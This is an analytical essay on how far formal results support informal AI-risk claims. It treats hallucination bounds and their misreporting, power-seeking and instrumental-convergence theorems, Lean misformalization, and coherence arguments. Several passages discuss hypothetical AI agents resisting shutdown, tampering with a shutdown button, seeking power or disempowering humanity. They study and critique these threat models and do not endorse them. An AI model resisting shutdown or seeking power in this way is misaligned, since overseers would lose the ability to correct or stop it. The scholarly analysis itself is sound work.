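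Ordinary pretraining works against this escape. If δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of the favoured texts up or down would improve the model's fit to the training text, so pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect base models to hallucinate. Post-training doesn't aim only at fit, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a simplified version of its theorem for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts several terms from that figure, including one that shrinks only slowly as the data grow. For a perfectly calibrated model and a 20% rate of one-off facts, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion. The simplified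 version is a fair approximation for very large datasets.

### What Kalai and colleagues said did not follow

Kalai and colleagues deny the nearest stronger claim, that hallucination is inevitable for language models in general, under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." They describe a system that answers what it can using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". They explain that, by their theorem, a model that never errs must be miscalibrated, so δ must be large.

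The passage meets the first two criteria, but it comes partway into the third section, after two technical paragraphs on calibration. The abstract limits the claim about natural statistical pressure to "pretrained language models" but doesn't add that other models can escape it. The denial is also missing from the paper's discussion of limitations, which covers six topics, including open-ended questions and ambiguous prompts.

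A day later OpenAI published a plain-language version, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which ends with five common claims, each paired with a "finding". The claim "Hallucinations are inevitable" is paired with "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." This correction is very plain, but the post also includes an earlier remark that "some errors are inevitable" even with labelled examples, and another finding is that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. The three statements are consistent because a wrong answer is different from a missing one, but a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

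The correction can also mislead. A model that always says "I don't know" is useless, and a lookup table is not what most people mean by a language model. These cases prove that some systems can avoid errors, but not that a broadly useful one can. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by others showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range. Results on the factual quiz SimpleQA, reported in the OpenAI post, fit a middle position. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 22% and 24%. Abstaining removed most of the errors, but more than half of the answers GPT-5-thinking-mini gave were still wrong.

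A low rate of one-off facts does not guarantee few errors, because the theorem gives only a lower bound on the error rate. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version that appeared in *Nature*, gives the example of book and article references. People usually mention a publication in several places, so one would expect few one-off references, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suspect that the cause is that neural networks are a poor way to store titles.

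The second concerns the word "hallucinate". In Kalai and Vempala's 2024 theorem, a fact is any statement that can occur in the training distribution. According to *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up study, a model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. A true sentence that no Wikipedia editor has written would count as a hallucination. Drawing a conclusion about falsehoods from the theorem requires the further assumption that statements missing from the data are untrue.

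The *Nature* version also states the main caution earlier. Right after the first birthday example, Kalai and colleagues note in brackets that this behaviour is "only expected from pretraining", and by the end of the introduction they describe hallucination as a product of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". The new title attributes hallucination to evaluation. But the abstract still contains the phrase "unavoidable errors", and only the surrounding sentences limit it to pretraining.

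### How the news carried it

Two weeks after the preprint, Swain (2025), in *OpenAI admits AI hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, not just engineering flaws*, wrote in the trade publication Computerworld that models will always hallucinate because of constraints that "cannot be solved through better engineering". Swain also quotes a sentence about GPT-5 from OpenAI's post, which lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception. Swain reports that the error rate is at least twice the judge's mistake rate, omitting both subtracted terms. Kalai and colleagues use a similar short form in their introduction, but with a sign meaning "approximately at least". Without the subtracted terms, the statement is false for the model that always says "I don't know", whose error rate is 0 when twice the judge's mistake rate is 1.

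Others repeated the claim. Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025) quoted Computerworld and said that AI would never stop hallucinating. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, which ScienceAlert also carried, calls hallucinations "mathematically inevitable". Illinois Tech's library guide, *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, tells students that "we now know" hallucinations are inevitable. It cites both Swain and the original paper, so it repeats the error despite including a reference to the correction.

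Some reports were mixed. The German technology site heise online put "apparently unavoidable" in the headline of *OpenAI Paper* and promised "a way out" just below it, but then told readers that, according to OpenAI's post, hallucinations cannot be avoided. A commentary from the business school IMD called hallucination an inevitability "unless the system says, 'I don't know'", which is close to the real exception. Ha's TechCrunch article, *Are bad incentives to blame for AI hallucinations?* (2025), led with the incentives but added that the problem would never go away completely.

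The accounts closest to the paper were about its other argument, that benchmarks reward guessing. InfoQ (2025) tied the unavoidable errors to pretraining, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI study links AI hallucinations to flawed testing incentives* focused on how tests penalise uncertainty.

These examples aren't a survey, so they can't show what share of readers got the wrong idea, but they suggest that position mattered. The argument about incentives opens both the abstract and the post, and even some reporters who got the inevitability wrong reported that argument correctly. The correction came in the middle of the paper and at the bottom of the post, and much of the coverage missed or reversed it. But "inevitable" also makes a better headline than "avoidable by declining to answer", and one episode isn't enough to separate the two explanations. The controlled experiments on caveats come from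 other fields.

One more sentence in the 2025 abstract might have helped more than the whole list in the post. It could have read, "The bound does not apply to models that abstain when uncertain, so hallucination is not inevitable after post-training."

### A statement for the corridor

For the example with three end states, a model statement could run as follows.

> An agent that perfectly maximises its average reward on this map does best by entering the room under four of the six ways of assigning three distinct rewards to the end states. It does not follow that a trained agent will probably enter the room, because four out of six is only a count of assignments, and training may make the two in which shutdown is best more likely. It also does not follow that the agent would resist people who tried to switch it off, because the map contains no people and "avoiding shutdown" means only choosing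 another path.

The first sentence includes the hypotheses, so anyone who quotes it alone still quotes something true. The second denies the nearest stronger claim and gives a reason, from which a researcher can see what to find out next, namely which rewards training tends to produce. The third addresses Turner's inference, in the thesis abstract, from avoiding deactivation to resisting correction. The sentences don't mention superintelligence or catastrophe, because an agent that may not even enter the room gives no grounds for claims about either.

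The statement is about a hundred words and would fit at the end of most abstracts. If an editor allowed only one sentence of caution, it should be the second, because the step from a count to a probability is the easiest to take without noticing.

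## Does writing the informal claim precisely expose a mismatch?

If a claim is vague, a denial of it will be vague too. "It does not follow that AI will seek power" could mean that nobody should expect a system to want a little more computing power, or that nobody should expect most systems to try to take control of the world. Critics of the power-seeking theorems have made the most progress by writing out the informal claim in full before comparing it with the theorem. This takes three steps.

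1. Write the target claim with its quantifiers: how many agents, in which situations, pursuing how much of what, and with what probability.
2. Write the theorem's conclusion in the same vocabulary, so that each part of it has a counterpart in the claim.
3. List what someone must add to get from the conclusion to the claim.

In the corridor example, someone might want to claim that most robots a company trains and places there will probably enter the room. The theorem shows that for any three distinct rewards, four of the six assignments make entering the room best for a perfect maximiser. The claim is about how many robots will probably enter, whereas the theorem is about how many assignments make entering best. To get from the theorem to the claim, one has to assume that the company's robots are close to perfect maximisers and that training is about as likely to produce one assignment as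 another.

Quantifiers change easily when nobody writes them down. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about why an AI might treat human override as a cost, builds on instrumental convergence, which it calls a "result", and states that capable agents converge on the same sub-goals "whatever their terminal goal". Bostrom's definition, which the paper quotes immediately afterwards, covers only "a wide range of final goals" and "many intelligent agents". The paper has turned a claim about many goals into a claim about every goal, and Bostrom's original argument was informal. The paper later concedes that the strength of the tendency is an open question.

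### Three claims in place of one

Bostrom's one-sentence definition holds that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad splits this into two claims and adds a third, which the argument for catastrophe seems to need.

| Claim | What it states | A parallel about people and money |
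|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations | Money would help most people with most of their aims |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things | Most people try to earn money |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | Most people would take over the world economy if they could |

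Thorstad uses money to show how much the claims differ. Money would help with many of Thorstad's aims, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Goal Realization concerns one goal at a time, but the agents in Goal Pursuit have many goals and must trade them off. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also concerns how far agents pursue a goal. Many people want a pay rise, but hardly any want to rule the world, partly because ruling it doesn't appeal to them.

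According to Thorstad, several philosophers who write about AI risk define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization, the weakest of the three. Their argument needs a stronger claim. In Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad follows, powerful AI agents become feasible and people have strong incentives to build them. Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some misaligned agents then seek power over humans, and this scales up to the disempowerment of humanity, which is a catastrophe. A reader who accepts Goal Realization because it is nearly obvious can easily accept the later steps without noticing that they concern what agents do.

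Even Goal Realization contains an undefined term. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad does the same with the informal argument that AI agents will resist shutdown. The argument is that staying in operation helps with a wide range of goals, so agents with those goals are likely to preserve themselves and therefore to avoid shutdown. Writing it with variables for the goal and the situation shows that it covers each goal separately. But an agent acts on all its goals together, and one of them may be to respect people's wishes.

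The argument also covers situations in general, while the worry about catastrophe concerns situations in which the agent's own actions would cause one. Those situations are special because a catastrophe would ruin many goals, such as a robot's goal of delivering parcels to people. Thorstad concludes that the argument needs further premises about what agents value and how strongly.

### When the theorem supports a different premise

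Once the target claim is written out, we can compare it with the claim the theorem supports. Thorstad argues that the shutdown result of Turner and colleagues most naturally supports Shutdown Avoidance, the claim that an agent whose goals would, if achieved, disempower humanity is likely to resist attempts to shut it down. This answers people who say that we could simply switch such a system off. But the claim assumes an agent with disastrous goals, so it can't show that such agents are likely to exist. Thorstad calls this "premise shifting", because the theorem supports a premise other than the one in dispute.

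The diagnosis is right, but the wording of Shutdown Avoidance doesn't fit the theorem very well, because the theorem isn't restricted to agents with disastrous goals. Its count includes reward functions that favour drinking tea as well as those that favour conquest. An earlier version, Thorstad's (2024) *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, was closer. It classed the result as Goal Pursuit for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but not for power.

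Even that slightly overstates the theorem, since Goal Pursuit concerns what agents are likely to do and the theorem counts reward functions. But the theorem is stronger than Goal Realization, which only requires that having something would help, while an optimal policy also takes into account the drawbacks and everything else the agent could have done. The theorem therefore falls somewhere between the two claims.

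The 2024 version describes other forms of premise shifting. A theorem can show that agents have some incentive to pursue power without showing that they would pursue it to the point of disaster. Or it can address a different kind of question, as in a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. In the model, a superintelligent agent moves resources between regions of the universe to maximise their total value. Roughly, the agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to drain any region whose resources would produce more value elsewhere. Thorstad accepts that a claim about such trade-offs might support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but then the support would come mainly from the agent's values, and instrumental convergence would add little.

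Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. One argument Thorstad considers for this conjecture is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open. However, disempowering humans could close off options, for example by leaving the agent fewer others to interact with, and an agent that values its options need not value them above everything else.

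The other way relies on the word "power". But in the theorem's sense, an agent that wanted to help people would seek power too. "AI agents will tend to seek power, so they may disempower us" sounds like a short step, but if we replace "seek power" with its definition, the argument becomes "AI agents will tend to move to states from which they could do well under many reward functions, so they may disempower us", which clearly needs another premise.

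### Defining the claim before proving anything

Tarsney works in the opposite order, first defining "power is a convergent instrumental goal" mathematically and then investigating whether it is true. The definition distinguishes three things the informal thesis could have meant. In each, an agent with randomly generated goals must choose between two situations, one of which ranks higher in power. Power is "weakly" convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the other, "strictly" convergent if it is more likely to, and "absolutely" convergent if it does so with probability 1.

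The ranking also needs a definition. For Tarsney, an agent's power is the range of outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, that it can bring about. There are several ways to define when one range is wider than another, and they give different rankings.

| The agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can bring about... | A random agent is... |
|---|---|
| everything it could in the other, and more | more likely to choose it |
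| everything it could in the other, with room to spare in every direction | certain to choose it |
| everything it could in the other, and more, after some relabelling of the outcomes | at least as likely to choose it |
| everything it could in the other, with room to spare in every direction, after some relabelling | more likely to choose it |

The corridor example shows how much this choice matters. Shutting down gives the agent one outcome, and entering the room gives it A, B or any gamble between them. The room's range contains the shutdown outcome only after shutdown is relabeled as A, and even then the range doesn't extend past that outcome in every direction. So only the third row applies, which guarantees that a random agent is at least as likely to enter as to shut down. This is weaker than the earlier count, where the agent entered in four out of six assignments, because the general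 result also has to cover cases where an extra option never changes which way the agent goes.

Tarsney then proves that no ranking of this kind can cover every choice. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. An agent that is happy with two of the outcomes should take the first option, which gives it a 100% chance of a good result instead of 80%. An agent that is happy with only one should take the second, which gives it a 60% chance instead of 50%. Which option a random agent is more likely to take depends on which sort of agent is more common, and ignorance about its goals doesn't settle that.

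Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but might predict little, because real options often can't be ranked by power. The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind would prefer any other situation, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The thesis therefore predicts more about an AI with a good chance of taking over than about one in a world of many powerful actors.

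The formal treatment also shows that the target claim usually omits the word "over", as in "power over humanity". Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested. Each friend has absolute power to decide the order, but none has taken power from the others. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power does tend to limit another's, but Tarsney leaves the question of when this happens to future work.

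### Gallow's biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow splits Bostrom's sentence in much the same place as Thorstad. The first claim is that having power and resources would probably be valuable for a superintelligence, which Gallow names Sia. The second is that it would probably be rational for Sia to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow, who won't try to become one because trying would take too much effort and probably fail. Gallow calls the common phrase "Sia will be incentivised" a motte-and-bailey, an argument that defends an easy claim and then relies on a harder one. People establish that success would be valuable and then conclude that Sia will try.

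Gallow tests the harder claim. Sia's desires are random, and an act counts as convergent if Sia is more likely to choose it than an even split between the options would suggest. In a one-off choice between two options, each is equally likely to be chosen, but with three or more, Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with many possible results is an average, which tends to fall in the middle. A predictable act is more likely to have a very high or very low value, and so more likely to rank first. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's example, three acts that leave different amounts to chance have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen.

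Gallow finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of choices. One is towards keeping its current desires, although Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The other is towards acts that allow more choices later, for much the same reason that most reward assignments in the corridor favour the room.

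Gallow shows that this last bias doesn't amount to a drive to survive. In one example, Sia chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its plans begin with roulette, so, all else being equal, a Sia that chooses a plan and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

Tarsney does find that survival is convergent, and the precise definitions show why Tarsney and Gallow differ. Tarsney assumes, as an idealisation, that a surviving agent could do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened if it had died, which means that surviving rules out no outcome that dying would allow. Gallow counts the agent's own choices as part of the outcome, so living idly and being destroyed are different results, and Sia may care which one it gets. Tarsney's simplification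 seems harmless for an AI that only wants coffee delivered, but it leaves out what matters to an AI that has learned to care whether it obeyed a request to stop.

A reader objected online that none of Gallow's models contains anything like acquiring resources or improving oneself. Gallow replied that the aim was to prove things about every decision, not a particular one. The objection has some merit, because a result that holds for every decision may reveal little about the decisions a superintelligence would actually face. Gallow agrees that predicting Sia's behaviour requires assumptions about those decisions.

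### What defenders can reply

If a theorem does not match a claim, the theorem does not support it, but the claim may still be true. Tarsney notes that Gallow's and Thorstad's arguments are mainly negative.

A defender can also say that a theorem may raise the probability of a claim it does not entail. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that advanced AI will tend to avoid shutdown. They also think there is a 90% chance that simple models will show this tendency if the claim is true, and a 60% chance if it is false. Learning that the simple models do show it should raise their 30% to about 39%.

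How much support a theorem gives depends on whether the result could easily have gone the other way. Gallow observes that if power is defined as the ability to pursue your ends at no cost, then it is useful by definition, just as cost-free birthday candles are. Anyone who understood that definition would have expected the result whether or not real AI is dangerous, so their 30% should not change. The power-seeking theorems are less trivial than that, but a defender who uses this reply should say roughly how surprising the theorem was.

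Defenders can also question whether the target claim needs to be so strong. Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns what a *wide range* of agents are *likely* to do, while Carlsmith's premise is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over humans. A single system that took control of the world would be enough for a catastrophe, so Thorstad seems to have asked for a stronger claim than necessary. Tarsney similarly argues that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is "more than enough to worry about".

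This is a good reply to the demand for "likely", but the theorems still don't show that any particular system will seek power. That would take evidence about how developers train the system and what it has learned, which the counting results leave out. Gallow adds that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, yet hardly anyone will pick either. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI agents will be anything close to random.

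Some defenders of an informal claim make it precise themselves. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith tries to give structure to a thesis that people too often leave "amorphous". He argues that the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over the world easily, and that without it an AI faces much more complicated trade-offs. Tarsney reached a similar condition, stated in terms of absolute power.

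### What a proof checker checks

Mathematicians have a more demanding way to write a claim precisely, which is to state it in Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the proof establishes the statement as written, barring a bug in the kernel. A person still has to judge whether the statement expresses what its author meant. A statement that doesn't is called a misformalization.

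*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection, run largely from Google DeepMind, of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations in it so far.

| Cause | Number | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 140 | The translator omits a condition from the source or uses the wrong quantifier |
| Semantic | 103 | The translator overlooks how Lean treats an object |
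| Implicit conventions | 23 | The source omits something that experts take for granted |
| Reporting | 15 | The statement has changed as people repeated it |
| Syntactic | 9 | Misplaced brackets, for example |
| Mathematical | 1 | The source itself contains a mistake or clearly isn't what its author intended |

One semantic error was in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean gives every polynomial an infinite list of coefficients, which are all zero beyond its highest power. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition. The definition looked correct, but a theorem that assumed it would have applied to no polynomials.

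These errors have already affected problems that AI systems solved, many of them from the collection of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI prover made by the company Harmonic, to prove the collection's Lean statement of Problem 124. The statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis. Luckily, Aristotle's proof didn't use it. If it had, the kernel would still have accepted the proof, but the result would have been weaker than the one Erdős asked for.

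Problem 728 was vague as posted online. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof on 4 January 2026, which Aristotle had built from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one reading of the problem, and at first nobody could tell whether Erdős had intended that reading. Mathematicians now regard the problem as fully resolved, but Lean could not determine which reading was intended, so people had to read the history of the question.

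Proof checkers work extremely well when the statement being proved is right. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle then formalised. The human authors noticed a gap in the draft only after the formal proof was finished: a function that should have sent different inputs to different outputs sometimes didn't. They translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked.

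A complete Lean proof rules out faulty reasoning, but Lean would also accept a flawless proof of a misread question. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents an AI system for formalising research papers, cites Google DeepMind's finding that only 6.5% of 200 graded AI solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct". It adds that a complete Lean proof closes this gap, but such a proof closes only the part that comes from faulty reasoning.

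*Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 statements from one of its benchmarks, which found that at least 14 were unfaithful to their sources. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning and four were impossible to prove as written. Only three were weaker than the claims they stood for, but these are the dangerous kind, because a prover could succeed and appear to have shown more than it had. The statements came from ordinary mathematics, and reviewers with expertise in both Lean and the subject had checked contributions to the collection.

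The collection has also shown the value of writing the statement before the proof, since provers who write their own statement can unintentionally choose one they are able to prove. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in 2026, the collection already had a Lean statement of the conjecture, and a formal proof against that statement confirmed the result. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow also used the collection's existing statement, apart from cosmetic changes. That statement follows the official prize problem, which offers four alternatives, so anyone can see that OpenAI established two of them, for fluids under an external force.

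### The corridor in Lean

A Lean formalisation of the corridor count would contain three end states, the rewards 10, 5 and 0, the six ways of matching them, and a claim that the largest reward lies outside the first state in four of the six. "Shutdown" would appear only as a name for that first state or in a comment, and changing the name would leave the proof valid. The file would contain no training process and no person who wants the agent to stop. Lean would rule out a mistake in the counting, which was not in doubt.

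Formalising could also introduce new mistakes. Suppose the earlier agent that dislikes tampering with its shutdown button values staying on at 100 and being off at 0, and subtracts 42 if it tampers. If tampering raises its chance of staying on from 50% to 90%, tampering is worth 90 − 42 = 48 and leaving the button alone is worth 50, so it leaves the button alone. The result changes if a translator declares these values as natural numbers in Lean. Lean's natural numbers can't go below zero, so 0 − 42 comes out as 0, and there is no penalty when the agent tampers and is switched off anyway. Tampering is now worth 0.9 × 58 = 52.2, so the agent tampers. *AIProver* (2026), another system for formalising research, instructs its AI to choose the type of number at the start for this reason.

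Alignment has a harder version of the problem because its central words, unlike "prime number", have no agreed definitions to translate. Tarsney needed four definitions of "more power", and Gallow thinks some definitions make the thesis trivial. *Formal Conjectures* asks contributors to accompany each new definition with small proved facts that show whether it behaves as expected. Anyone can do this on paper for the definition of power in the power-seeking theorems, with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. Under that definition, a patient agent that can settle in any of 99 rooms, identical except for the wallpaper, has power 99/100, while one that can choose only between ruling the world and not ruling it has power 2/3.

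## What does a model where the claim fails show?

A countermodel is a case in which the assumptions hold and the conclusion is false. One countermodel, even an unrealistic one, is enough to refute the claim that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Researchers test whether a theorem needs a particular hypothesis by dropping it, keeping the others, and looking for a case in which the theorem's conclusion fails. They also test popular readings of a theorem by keeping every hypothesis and looking for a case in which the reading is false. Such a case doesn't contradict the theorem, but it proves that the reading depends on a further assumption.

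The slippery corridor tested a hypothesis by removing the agent's certainty about where it would end up. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, the room went from being the best choice in four of the six assignments to the best in two.

### Two changes to the corridor

To test the reading instead, one can keep the dry floor and the perfect maximiser but change how likely each assignment is. In the earlier example, a company's training put 90% of its weight on the two assignments that favour shutdown, and the agent usually shut down. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the agent will probably enter the room.

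Training doesn't have to be nearly that selective. If it makes each of the two shutdown assignments more than twice as likely as each of the other four, the agent will shut down more often than not. With 99 end states in the room, the factor has to be more than 99. A company that trains its system to accept shutdown is aiming for a much stronger bias than either of these, though it may not succeed.

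Thorstad argues that we can learn something about an agent from the shuffled versions only if it could easily have had those values. Thorstad's example of the albino snake made a similar point.

The other change, to the map, replaces the single shutdown state with a standby region, where the agent settles for good into one of three harmless ways of idling. With A and B, there are now five end states and 120 ways to assign five distinct rewards to them. The highest reward is in the standby region in 72 of the 120, so most assignments now favour switching off.

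The theorem still holds for this map because it concerns one end state at a time. For any one of the three ways of idling, 96 of the 120 assignments make it best to settle somewhere else, but in 48 of those 96 the best end state is another way of idling. Most assignments favoured the room in the original example because it treated shutdown as a single state. Applying the theorem to shutdown relies on that modelling choice, which few summaries of the result mention.

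### Dreamland

Thorstad develops this objection into what he calls the Dreamland Problem. In one of Turner and colleagues' example environments, an agent can go left into one room, right into another, or shut down in a state it can never leave. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent might, for example, count sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave the network.

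If the network is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem about keeping options open then implies that, whatever the discount rate, at least as many shuffled versions of the agent's goals make Dreamland the best choice as make either room the best choice.

Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the shutdown argument with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then engineers can easily remove the danger by offering their agents a Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it gives up the counting argument, because if an agent would treat a huge network of states like a single state, it matters little that the original shutdown state was only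 one state.

Defenders who give the second answer can save part of the argument by claiming that an agent's goals usually distinguish many ways of staying on and few ways of being off, which is plausible for a robot that delivers parcels. In the standby example, an agent that doesn't care how it idles has, in effect, three outcomes to rank, and standby comes out best in a third of cases instead of three-fifths. But counting states can't establish what trained agents care about. The dilemma succeeds against the argument as Turner and colleagues first presented it, and it identifies the premise defenders need to add.

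### The coherence argument

The longest-running dispute over countermodels in AI alignment concerns coherence theorems. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives every outcome a number, averages those numbers using the outcomes' probabilities, and picks the option with the highest average. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In *There are no coherence theorems*, a forum post from 2023, Thornley reconstructs an argument that had circulated for about fifteen years:

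1. There are theorems to the effect that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we can represent sufficiently advanced AI agents as maximising expected utility.

Writers often add the step that agents like this pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown. Rohin Shah gave a countermodel to this step in 2018, and Thornley later gave one to the first premise.

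### The robot that twitches

Shah's countermodel is a robot that only twitches. We can define a utility function that gives 1 whenever the robot does what it would do given everything that has happened so far, and 0 otherwise. The robot scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score, so it maximises expected utility. The same construction works for an agent that always chooses the option labelled "A", and for anything else that behaves in some definite way. Hardly anyone would describe the twitching robot as pursuing a goal, so maximising expected utility does not by itself make an agent goal-directed.

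The recipe needs care if the robot's life can end early. Suppose its next twitch would send it off a cliff. If it held still once, it would lose one point but could then earn many more by twitching safely for years. The designer of the countermodel can fix this by setting all scores to 0 after the first time the robot holds still.

The recipe works because the function assigns numbers to whole histories rather than to results. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has spent money to end up where they started, but they may have wanted the trip. If an agent can care about how it reaches a result as well as the result itself, no sequence of choices is evidence of a mistake.

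Shah also offered an intuitive argument that most of the conditions behind expected utility concern choices under uncertainty. In a world without chance, they would rule out little more than circular preferences, yet an AI with bad goals would be just as dangerous there. It would be strange if so weak a condition were the source of the danger. Shah agreed that people might well build goal-directed systems because such systems are useful, but that is a prediction about people and needs its own evidence.

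### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that the twitching robot is possible but thinks people have concluded too much from it. Shah's argument is about what follows logically, but people worried about AI want to know which behaviours are likely. Coherence considerations could leave every behaviour possible and still make some much more common than others.

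Grace also argues that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function for it. Suppose an assistant bot buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. An observer could say that the bot wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it actually wants the owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently from one deal to the next, then it is wasting money that it cares about and has a reason to change.

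Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple is happy to sit there. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once its passengers settle their argument.

Agents might become more coherent because they revise their own preferences, because their designers or training favour more consistent versions, or because consistent agents outcompete inconsistent ones. Grace guesses that an agent usually becomes a tidier version of what it already was. One that is indifferent about buying a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones might settle on a price of twelve. It is much less likely to develop an unrelated goal, such as riding dolphins or making one precise series of twitches. Inconsistent agents also waste effort, like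 a company that rotates three chief executives with different plans. The tidier version would therefore tend to pursue its goals more forcefully, which is the kind of behaviour people worry about.

Grace notes that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that after hundreds of thousands of years it has not made human beings consistent. Grace also says the argument doesn't obviously apply to a system with nothing like preferences, and adds in a footnote that it isn't clear that an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform.

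The reply is right about the logic, because a single possible robot can't refute a claim about what is probable. The reply also makes the conclusion depend on guesses about how agents change under pressure, which experiments can test. The best support for these guesses probably comes from reinforcement learning on long tasks, since training that scores only the final result penalizes a system that wastes resources along the way.

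### The egg and the album

Thornley disputed the first premise, that the theorems exist. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that we can represent an agent as an expected utility maximiser if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, including Completeness. It does not involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes Completeness and Transitivity, so it does not apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

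Incomplete preferences differ from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone offered their long-lost wedding album in exchange for their Fabergé egg may have no preference between the two, and adding a dollar to the egg may not create one. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

Let A+ be the egg with a dollar, B the album, and A the egg without the dollar. The owner prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. The owner starts with A+, swaps it for B, and then swaps B for A. Neither swap goes against the owner's preferences, but the owner ends up with only the egg and could have kept the dollar too. This is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by their own standards. Philosophers have used money pumps to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

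The argument fails if the owner follows the rule of never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Having given up A+, the owner refuses A and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against the owner's preferences, because the owner doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose an agent turned down A+ and must now choose between B and C. The rule could require it to act against its preferences only if it forbade B for being worse than A+ and the agent liked C even less than B. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A+, so an agent that could see this choice coming would have kept A+.

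So an agent can avoid ever pursuing a dominated strategy and still not be representable as maximising expected utility over eggs and albums. Such an agent meets the condition in the first premise, but the promised conclusion is false. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts the point and credits Petersen (2023) with a more formal version of the rule. It also explains why Completeness matters so much. Gustafsson's 2022 book, the most extensive set of money-pump arguments, first argues for Completeness and then uses it to derive the other conditions, so without Completeness those derivations lack a premise.

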